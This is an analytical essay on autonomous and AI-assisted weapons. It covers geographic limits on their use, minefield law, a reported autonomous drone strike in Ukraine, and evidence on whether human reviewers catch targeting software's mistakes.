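The weapon performs the same in the desert and in the busy district, but in the district more than half of its strikes hit civilian vehicles. Confining it to a smaller box around the same military vehicles prevents 15 of the 20 strikes on civilian vehicles. If dust, a new camera angle or an unfamiliar type of lorry raises the false-match rate to 5%, the small box becomes more dangerous to civilians than the whole district was before. An increase that large is plausible, given how much accuracy Shaya's radar network lost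 outside the scenes it was trained on.

Suppose a weapon correctly matches 90% of military vehicles and wrongly matches 1% of civilian ones. Half of its strikes will be on civilian vehicles when there are 90 of them for each military vehicle. If the false-match rate is 5%, that happens with only 18. In general, this ratio is the match rate for military vehicles divided by the false-match rate. A commander therefore needs to know both the traffic and the error rate to tell whether most strikes in an attack would be on civilian vehicles.

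A smaller area is also not always better. The small box works because it excludes three-quarters of the civilian vehicles and none of the military ones. If it excluded three-quarters of both, 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles would remain. The weapon would make 4.5 correct strikes and 5 wrong ones, so the share of wrong strikes would still be 53%. Fewer civilians would die, but the attack would achieve much less.

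The average error rate can also be misleading, because false matches may not be spread evenly. Suppose the 1% consists entirely of 20 quarry lorries that the weapon always mistakes for army trucks. Limiting the weapon to the small box prevents none of these wrong strikes if the quarry lies inside the box, and all of them if it lies outside. The commander needs to know which civilian vehicles the weapon confuses with targets and where those vehicles are.

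A cap on the number of strikes limits how many can be wrong, but it doesn't reduce the share of strikes that are wrong. If the weapon could strike only ten times in the busy district and encountered the vehicles in random order, it would hit about five civilian vehicles and five military ones.

Lawyers on opposite sides of the treaty debate draw similar conclusions about such places. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or does not know what else could trigger them. That would rule out both the small box and the busy district. Cherry and Johnson think existing law and American procedures are sufficient, but they write that a weapon unable to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones may not operate where both are present. They do not specify how many false matches make a weapon "unable". Wood would instead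 ask whether five wrong strikes were excessive for the military gain and whether the commander had a less harmful alternative.

### Defending ships at sea

A warship's close-in defence system is the most familiar example of an autonomous weapon used in a limited area. It protects one ship, reaches only a short distance and usually fires over open water. Cherry and Johnson name the high seas, the underwater environment and uninhabited deserts as places where civilians are unlikely to be present, so a commander would generally not have to weigh civilian deaths against the military gain.

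The weapon's errors also matter less in an empty place. In the invented desert example, a false-match rate ten times higher would still produce only 0.2 wrong strikes. This is an advantage of limits on place, because a commander can often be more certain that a stretch of sea is empty than that a recognition system will work as well as it did in tests.

Limits on place are only one of the safeguards on ships' defence systems. These systems fire at objects that move like missiles, which few civilian objects do, and an operator can usually intervene. Their use at sea therefore cannot show how safe a weapon with a looser target profile would be in the same waters. For example, a missile that searched for warships by their outline would have to distinguish them from any merchant ships nearby.

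Civilians may also be present at sea. Boulanin and colleagues mention declaring and enforcing exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft. Enforcement matters because a fishing crew may not have heard the announcement. Ships also carry their weapons into straits and harbours, where the crew has to switch modes or keep a closer watch. Armies use the technology on land too. The US Army uses a land-based version of the Phalanx, a naval close-in gun, against rockets and mortar shells. These targets are still distinctive, but when the gun hits them over a town, the wreckage can fall on people.

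### The rules on minefields

States have written their most detailed limits on place for mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The main modern rules for land mines are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

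The protocol offers two main options for anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand. Under one, the army marks the perimeter, has soldiers monitor the area, and uses fencing or other means "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". A person about to enter must be able to see the marking. The signs must be triangles of at least 28 by 20 centimetres or squares with sides of at least 15 centimetres. They must be red or orange with a reflecting yellow border and carry the word "mines" in a local language. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties.

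The other option is for the mines to disable themselves. This is compulsory for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could survive the first month, but no more than ten could still work after four months. If 1,000 did survive, the backup would have to disable at least 99% of them.

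Designers could set similar failure rates for an autonomous drone's boundary, for example by requiring that no more than one drone in a thousand be able to attack after its time limit. Testers could measure drones against that rate, whereas a duty only to fit a self-deactivation device leaves open how often the device may fail.

The minefield rules also protect civilians in a way that a drone's boundary does not. A fence shows civilians where the danger is, and the legal test is whether it keeps them out. The edge of a drone's search area exists only in its software, so civilians can cross it without knowing. An army can broadcast a warning, but it may be reluctant to announce exactly where and when it will attack. The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies with or without a fence, so without one, the commander must rely much more on watching the area.

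Even a physical boundary can fail when the fighting moves. The protocol excuses an army from marking, monitoring and clearing its minefield if enemy action forces it out of the area. The force that takes over must protect civilians there "to the maximum extent feasible", but it may not know where the mines are. The protocol is also weaker for anti-vehicle mines, the closest equivalent of a drone that attacks vehicles. Those scattered by artillery or aircraft need self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

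The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is evidence that governments distrusted limits on place and time, but weak evidence that the 1996 limits failed, because those limits came into force only on 3 December 1998, after states had adopted the ban. Mines are also a harder case in one respect, because they can stay active for years while residents return. A drone with half an hour of battery life poses that danger only if it crashes with its warhead intact.

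### The front in Ukraine

Many people have left the land closest to the front in Ukraine, so parts of it resemble the empty area that a limit on place is supposed to provide. But others have stayed, and drones also fly past the trenches into inhabited towns.

The best-documented strike by a drone that chose its own target took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. As one approached, its software selected what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed them and hit a block of flats where people had taken shelter. The strike killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

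The operators chose a place where civilians were present. The software may have worked as its developers intended. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its military use or some other circumstance makes it a lawful target, so a weapon can correctly recognise propane tanks and still attack something protected. As the miss shows, a weapon may also select a lawful target but hit the house next to it, a danger that the vehicle example leaves out.

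The evidence that no person chose the final target is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Meduza (2026), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that none was transmitting. An unencrypted minicomputer contained terrain images and code that showed what the software could recognise. Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

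It is less clear how common such attacks are. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said Ukraine was detecting dozens of these drones a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. His figure is not backed by published wreckage or records for each case. Ukraine is running its own tests of target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those attacks.

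Some other accounts rely on manufacturers' claims. According to the news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026), the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test about two years earlier. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says that its targeting module raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine's defence ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's September tests, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

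Even if all these figures are accurate, they are of little help in judging the danger to civilians. They measure how often the drones hit their intended targets, which corresponds to the 90% in the vehicle example. The number of wrong strikes depends on the equivalent of the 1%, which neither the company's hit rate nor the ministry's count measures. A module that doubled the hit rate could make a drone safer or more dangerous for passing traffic.

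#### Boundaries under jamming

Both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation. A drone that loses its satellite signal needs another way to check whether it is inside the permitted area. One way is to compare the view from its camera with stored pictures of the ground. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U attack drone uses the method to depend less on satellites.

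Matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground could let a drone enforce a boundary under jamming, but it also lets the drone keep attacking where jamming would once have stopped it. The stored pictures may also be out of date after snow or heavy shelling. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger civilians or friendly troops. He expected operators to remain involved, for example by guiding a drone to the target area before it began searching by itself.

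Most drones with machine vision in Ukraine, like those in Operation Spiderweb, only complete the last seconds of an attack on a target that an operator has chosen, so they are not autonomous weapons. Little can change in that time, though a car may still drive up beside the target after the operator has lost the video feed. The risk grows if the software loses track of the target and has to find it again. If a lorry disappears behind a building, for example, the software may follow a different lorry that comes out on the other side.

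Outsiders can hardly tell the two kinds of drone apart, since they may have the same body, camera and computer. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could examine the software only because nobody had encrypted it. A treaty limit on place would face the same problem, because inspectors might need an intact and readable computer from the wreckage to check an army's claim that it had set a tight boundary.

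### Civilians who move, and fighters who hide among them

One objection to limits on place is that civilians move. If an evacuation sent another 1,500 vehicles through the small box in the example, the expected number of wrong strikes would rise back to 20, as many as in the whole district. Supporters reply that the limits must therefore also cover time. This reply is convincing for a ten-minute attack on a road that someone is watching and can close, but much less so for a drone that searches for an hour beyond radio range, especially since an attack may itself cause people to flee.

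Another objection is that a ban on using autonomous weapons among civilians would give a refuge to enemies who shelter there. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that modern wars typically involve unmarked fighters who move and hide among the population. But the limit protects these fighters only from weapons that choose their own targets. The attacker can still send infantry, or a drone whose operator approves each strike. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, the attacker still has duties towards civilians when the enemy uses them as shields.

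This reply does not remove the military disadvantage where jamming rules out an operator and infantry cannot get close. Civilians also remain at risk, because fighters who know that autonomous weapons may not enter towns have one more reason to move into them, and other weapons will follow them there. The objection is a good reason to take these drawbacks into account, but a weapon with a high false-match rate is still just as dangerous in a crowded street.

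A commander may declare a zone closed to civilians and then treat anyone who remains as an enemy, even though some people will be too old or ill to leave and others will not have heard the order. Boulanin and colleagues stress that clearing an area does not relieve the user of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Civilians who stay keep their protection. Supporters of exclusion zones can accept this because the purpose of a zone is to reduce the number of civilians at risk.

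Suppose that 95% of the 500 civilian vehicles leave the small box after a warning. With the original target profile and a false-match rate of 1%, the weapon would wrongly strike an average of only 0.25 of the 25 that remain. But if the commander assumed that every vehicle still moving was hostile, and set the weapon to attack them all, it would hit 20 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones. That is more civilian vehicles than it would have hit if nobody had declared the zone.

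## Whether people notice and correct the machine's mistakes

If a person had looked at each vehicle before the weapon struck, many of the 25 civilian vehicles left in the closed zone might have survived. The number saved would depend on how often that person recognised a false match. Researchers have found that people are very good at catching a machine's mistakes in some tasks and very bad at it in others.

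Suppose a reviewer must approve every strike in the smaller box described earlier, where the software picks out 18 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. The reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the military vehicles, which leaves 16.2 correct strikes. The number of wrong strikes depends on the share of the civilian vehicles that the reviewer rejects. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

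| Smaller box | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 18 | 5 | 22% |
| Reviewer catches 70% of false matches | 16.2 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Reviewer catches 30% | 16.2 | 3.5 | 18% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, no reviewer | 18 | 25 | 58% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, reviewer catches 70% | 16.2 | 7.5 | 32% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, reviewer catches 30% | 16.2 | 17.5 | 52% |

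The reviewer who catches 30% prevents only 1.5 wrong strikes and blocks 1.8 correct ones. Rejecting one vehicle in ten at random would not change the share of strikes that are wrong. Even with the good reviewer, the software makes more wrong strikes in unfamiliar conditions than it made alone in familiar ones. The catch rate may also fall in unfamiliar conditions, because dust that causes software errors also degrades the reviewer's image.

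A reviewer of proposed strikes also sees only what the software selects. A commentary in War on the Rocks distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has already removed the alternatives, the commander may not realise there was a choice.

### Five ways for oversight to fail

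Psychologists divide automation bias errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farm lorry because the screen labels it an army truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an operator with a veto might let a strike go ahead beside an occupied house because the software had not flagged anyone inside.

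People can also reject a machine's good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An averse reviewer in the vehicle example would reject more than 10% of the true targets. This would weaken the army's attack but would not directly endanger civilians. Aversion is much more dangerous when the machine correctly identifies something as civilian and the operator doesn't believe it.

A different problem is that people lose attention during long monitoring. In the desert example, the software produced 18 correct matches for every 0.02 false ones, so a reviewer would see about 900 true targets before the first civilian vehicle. Few people would still be looking carefully by then. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy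 varied. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

Tiredness affects people's confidence as well as their attention. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats using software that marked possible targets. The marks did not improve their performance at the times of day when they were most alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A commander would then learn less from asking a tired operator how sure they were.

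People checking a machine's output often have too little time and too many cases at once. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives an example in which a drone rapidly sends a list of targets to the fighter pilot it accompanies, and the pilot overlooks the one civilian aircraft on the list. Staff on the ground can face the same problem. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a decision-support system called Maven so that twenty people could match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. If the number of targets stayed the same, each person would be responsible for about a hundred times as many as before.

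### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A person still made the decision to fire. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, describes what the soldiers saw and why they believed it.

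The symbol on the operators' radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking the object to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Believing they were under attack, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software had worked as its developers intended. It recognised missiles largely by their flight path, and its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began descending towards its base. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

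The aircraft did not answer the encrypted query because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them that the aircraft was friendly.

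This makes the case a poor example of automation bias in the narrow sense, since the soldiers had almost no evidence against the machine's classification to ignore. The army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The board concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been much riskier if the missile had been real.

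The American investigation put more emphasis on the aircraft's faulty equipment. It found that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). In the same campaign, a Patriot unit also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

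On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting the kind of code that airliners use. But crew members believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

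Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, but this overstates what the system did. Aegis supplied correct data on altitude and transmissions, and people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The screens showed the altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew misread or disregarded correct data under stress, but Aegis had not given them an identification to reject.

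The operators in Kuwait might have spared the Tornado if they had been more suspicious of the machine, whereas the crew of the Vincennes might have spared the airliner if they had paid closer attention to their machine's data. An army therefore cannot prevent both kinds of accident by telling operators to trust machines more, or to trust them less.

### Reviewing targets in Gaza

The most disputed recent evidence concerns Israeli decision-support software in Gaza, where people still ordered the attacks. Israeli military sources told +972 Magazine, in an investigation summarised by Responsible Statecraft, that a system called Lavender scored every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas militant.

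*Black Box Warfare*, an academic study of Israeli military personnel, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. Many operators reportedly trusted the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, the figure most often quoted for review time. Both figures come from a passage of the study that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

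The Israeli army, by contrast, calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma in the Journal of Defence Studies. It has also said that its analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by The Washington Post. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

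Both accounts could be partly true. A commander who accepts a low level of confidence lets more doubtful names through, and a reviewer with 20 seconds can do little to remove them. A short final check would be less of a problem if other analysts had already studied the person for hours. The army has not published records of its review times, so outsiders cannot tell how common short checks were.

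Short reviews are tempting because the reported number of targets is so large. One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours, or about 770 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. An army that wanted the longer review would have to assign many more analysts or consider far fewer names.

### What experiments with soldiers and cadets have found

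*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports the largest of the recent military experiments. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. They found no automation bias. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

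This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to a computer, but much weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. The study compared two sources of a recommendation, and a reviewer who approves fewer strikes from software may be rejecting correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. The participants also knew researchers were studying them, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

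The experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often people catch a machine's mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

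In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the modelled chance of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7% of mistakes, because someone who had already chosen the wrong answer had no need to switch and was not counted as following the advice. The public also struggled with the task itself, getting 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. The analysis allowed for this difference, but the result cannot show that military training made the cadets better at resisting bad advice.

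Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45% of trials with AI advice. This figure seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. If it did not, the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions, because only about half of the advice was correct. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how common aversion is.

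Australian researchers found that labels imitating image-recognition software had no statistically significant effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot, whether the labels were correct or not. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiments, which involved 81 trainees in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, some of them labelled, and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops.

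The trainees relied on their own eyes and sometimes misjudged what they saw. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that 77.6% of decisions were correct with clear footage and 69.4% with blurred footage. For a wrongly labelled man in military clothing, seen clearly, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% if he held a rifle and 32% if he held an unusually shaped camera. The trainees would therefore have shot the man with the camera in most such cases. They remained very confident even when they were wrong.

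The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Some also found the clips slow enough that they had time to look for themselves. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. An operator whose software had been right for six months might give much more weight to a label.

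Civilians doing a harder task usually changed their answers when the machine disagreed with them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in a university sample changed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the university sample, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

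Participants deferred to the robot even though it had said that it could make mistakes and they had seen a reminder that errors could kill children. The robot's agreement also did harm, though less obviously. People who kept their first answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian trainees could watch the person throughout the clip, and the cadets could compare wing shapes with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, so it was reasonable for them to give weight to a robot they thought competent. People probably resist wrong advice best when they have good evidence of their own. An operator watching a clear picture of a lorry has such evidence, but the soldiers at the Patriot's radar screen lacked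 it, as does an analyst who sees only a name and a score.

Earlier work also found that people's reliance on machines varies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the aircraft task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias in that study varied with people's background in AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly outside the military. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were greatest in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the machine.

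None of the military experiments reproduced the conditions in which an experienced crew would be most likely to fail. The cadets and trainee officers had less experience than the crews who run air defence systems, but they were rested, had only a few cases to decide and knew that the advice was being tested. An operator at the end of a night shift may have seen hundreds of correct matches and may believe that hesitation will kill friendly soldiers, so the cadets' 8.3% is not a reliable estimate of how often such an operator would follow wrong advice.

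### Whether an estimate of civilian deaths changes the judgement

Software can also influence the reviewer's judgement of proportionality. According to the NZ Herald, the Israeli army estimated how many civilians a bombing would harm by combining image recognition on drone footage with signals from mobile phones. Such an estimate can help a commander who would otherwise have to guess, but some lawyers fear that it also makes proportionality look like arithmetic. A commander may give less weight to injuries, lost homes and other harm that the software does not quantify.

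The Israeli figures do not settle whether this happened in Gaza. A former legal adviser to the army told the newspaper that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level terrorist. The human rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers, said the ratio had risen to about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. If these accounts are right, people became willing to accept far more civilian deaths. But the war followed the Hamas attack of October 2023, which could have changed commanders' attitudes without any software. People also chose the ratio, whatever method the army used to count civilians.

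The closest experiment, described in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), tested moral advice rather than harm estimates. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with either a talking robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, 30 of the 62 moved in that direction. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

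The cadets evidently changed their judgements easily, in either direction, but every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. The task also left out the military advantage of a particular attack, which the legal test requires. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would show commanders the same attack with and without a software estimate of civilian deaths, and vary whether the estimate was right.

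Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany are more concerned about the number of attacks. The law permits armies to strike lawful targets but doesn't require them to, and armies have often held back because they could not find or attack every target. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with software that finds fifty a day. If each strike killed two civilians and each target was important enough to justify those deaths, the human process would lead to 200 civilian deaths in a year, and the software, running every day, to 36,500. Each attack could still pass the proportionality test, because the test considers one attack at a time.

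One response they explore is a stricter rule for attacks that use such software. States could presume a strike unlawful if it is expected to kill more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow strikes that harm civilians only when the target is of high value. A fixed number would limit total harm without relying on a reviewer's alertness. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and that an enemy might place more civilians around its forces to push the expected deaths above the threshold.

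### Remedies and their evidence

Giving operators more time helps mainly when new evidence arrives. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have given the Patriot's software new evidence. Holbrook's participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but they still deferred to the robot because the picture no longer showed the symbol. Extra time is most useful when operators can move the camera, query another sensor or call someone closer to the target. Air defence crews may not have that option, as in Kuwait, where the crew had only a minute.

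The case for independent sources is stronger, though the evidence comes more from accidents than from controlled trials. The British board thought that a better view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. A second reviewer might also help. In the smaller box, if two reviewers each caught 70% of false matches independently and both had to approve a strike, wrong strikes would fall from 1.5 to 0.45, but correct strikes would also fall, to 14.6. The gain could be much smaller if the second reviewer knew that the first had approved the strike.

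Armies can also protect a single reviewer's independence by asking for an answer before showing the machine's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier findings that this order improves accuracy and reduces over-reliance, though in settings without explicit time pressure. But answering first is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants did so, and most reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making the advice available only on request, or requiring a period of deliberation before it appears. They cite a study in which similar measures reduced over-reliance, but its participants were planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to approving air strikes.

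Explanations have had mixed results. In *Black Box Warfare*, detailed information removed the gap between people's trust in software and their trust in human officers, which is an improvement only if the software deserved the extra trust. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a display for people checking the work of civilian AI agents to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A commander who judged such a display by its users' confidence would think it much better than it was.

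A display of uncertainty could tell the reviewer where to look hardest. The West Point cadets responded to that kind of information, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. But the description in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets' response would help only if real descriptions were accurate. A misleading figure, such as the 98% confidence with which a network labelled a farm lorry an army truck, could make the reviewer less careful when the software was wrong.

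Test cases would measure a reviewer's performance directly. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. An army could insert recordings of known civilian vehicles among the proposed targets, with safeguards so that approving one could never release a weapon. With 20 test cases, a reviewer who catches 70% of false matches would usually catch between 10 and 18, and one who catches 30% would usually catch between 2 and 10, so the test would usually distinguish them. It would also make false matches more common, which might keep reviewers alert in places where the software seldom errs. These benefits follow from the design of the test, and none of the military experiments measured them. The recordings would also have to resemble the mistakes the software makes in the area of operations, because a reviewer who recognises every school bus may still fail to recognise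 a quarry lorry as civilian.

A cap on workload would stop an army from using faster software to give each person more targets. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can handle at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift without breaks. The experiments did not vary the number of cases per person enough to show when accuracy starts to fall, so an army would have to find its own limit by testing crews through a full shift. It would also need a rule for targets beyond the limit. If the weapon attacks them unless somebody objects, the cap would not protect the civilians among them.

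## What commanders must be taught about the weapon

Recordings of quarry lorries are a useful test for reviewers only if the army already knows that its software mistakes quarry lorries for targets. A commander needs the same knowledge to draw a boundary that excludes the quarry, or to require a person to approve every strike near it. Armies have to teach commanders this before the battle, because a commander cannot measure a weapon's error rate while it is searching for targets.

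### What the commander needs to know

Wood's questions for commanders, described earlier, cover what a weapon does reliably, what it does poorly and when it is likely to hit civilians. To answer them for a drone that hunts vehicles, a commander has to know which features the drone responds to, not just that it recognises tanks. A commander who knows that it responds to a hot engine beneath a long, thin shape can guess that it may mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a tank. Testers have to identify these features by showing the drone many lookalikes.

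The commander also needs error rates for the expected terrain, weather and vehicle types, and the number of tests behind each rate. The figures in this test sheet are invented.

| Conditions | Civilian vehicles tested | Wrongly matched | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, dry | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Farmland, dry | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Farmland, snow | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Town | 0 | – | Unknown |

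The sheet doesn't show that the drone is safest in snow, though a commander who reads only the last column might conclude that it is. Even if the drone wrongly matched 7% of civilian vehicles in snow, it would make no mistakes on forty of them about one time in twenty. It could easily be more dangerous on snowy farmland than on dry farmland, and nothing on the sheet justifies sending it into a town.

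Commanders must also learn what the drone does when it loses its radio link, and whether they can change that setting. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026 would require, as far as practicable, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous system. Remote manual control needs a working link, so commanders would still have to know how the drone behaves without one.

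Finally, the commander must know what each software update changed. For example, a commander told only that retraining had improved the Dutch detector against camouflage would be wrong about multi-spectral covers.

### Control through command responsibility

*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) makes this knowledge part of the definition of meaningful human control. Miller, a US Army lawyer, observes that the law holds commanders responsible for the operation as a whole, though they do not control every pull of a trigger. They direct the operation through planning, rules of engagement, training and discipline. He therefore defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. Under this definition, the weapon's design must let commanders understand its capabilities and limitations and explain them to their forces. It must also let them restrict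 at least when and where the weapon operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

Miller applies the definition to an imaginary anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander uses it only on roads far from towns, when civilian traffic is light, and perhaps puts up roadblocks. That frees attack helicopters to support the infantry in the towns, where pilots are better than the weapon at telling fighters from civilians. To use the weapon nearer the towns, the commander can add areas that it must not fire on. If it cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person must supervise it or approve its strikes.

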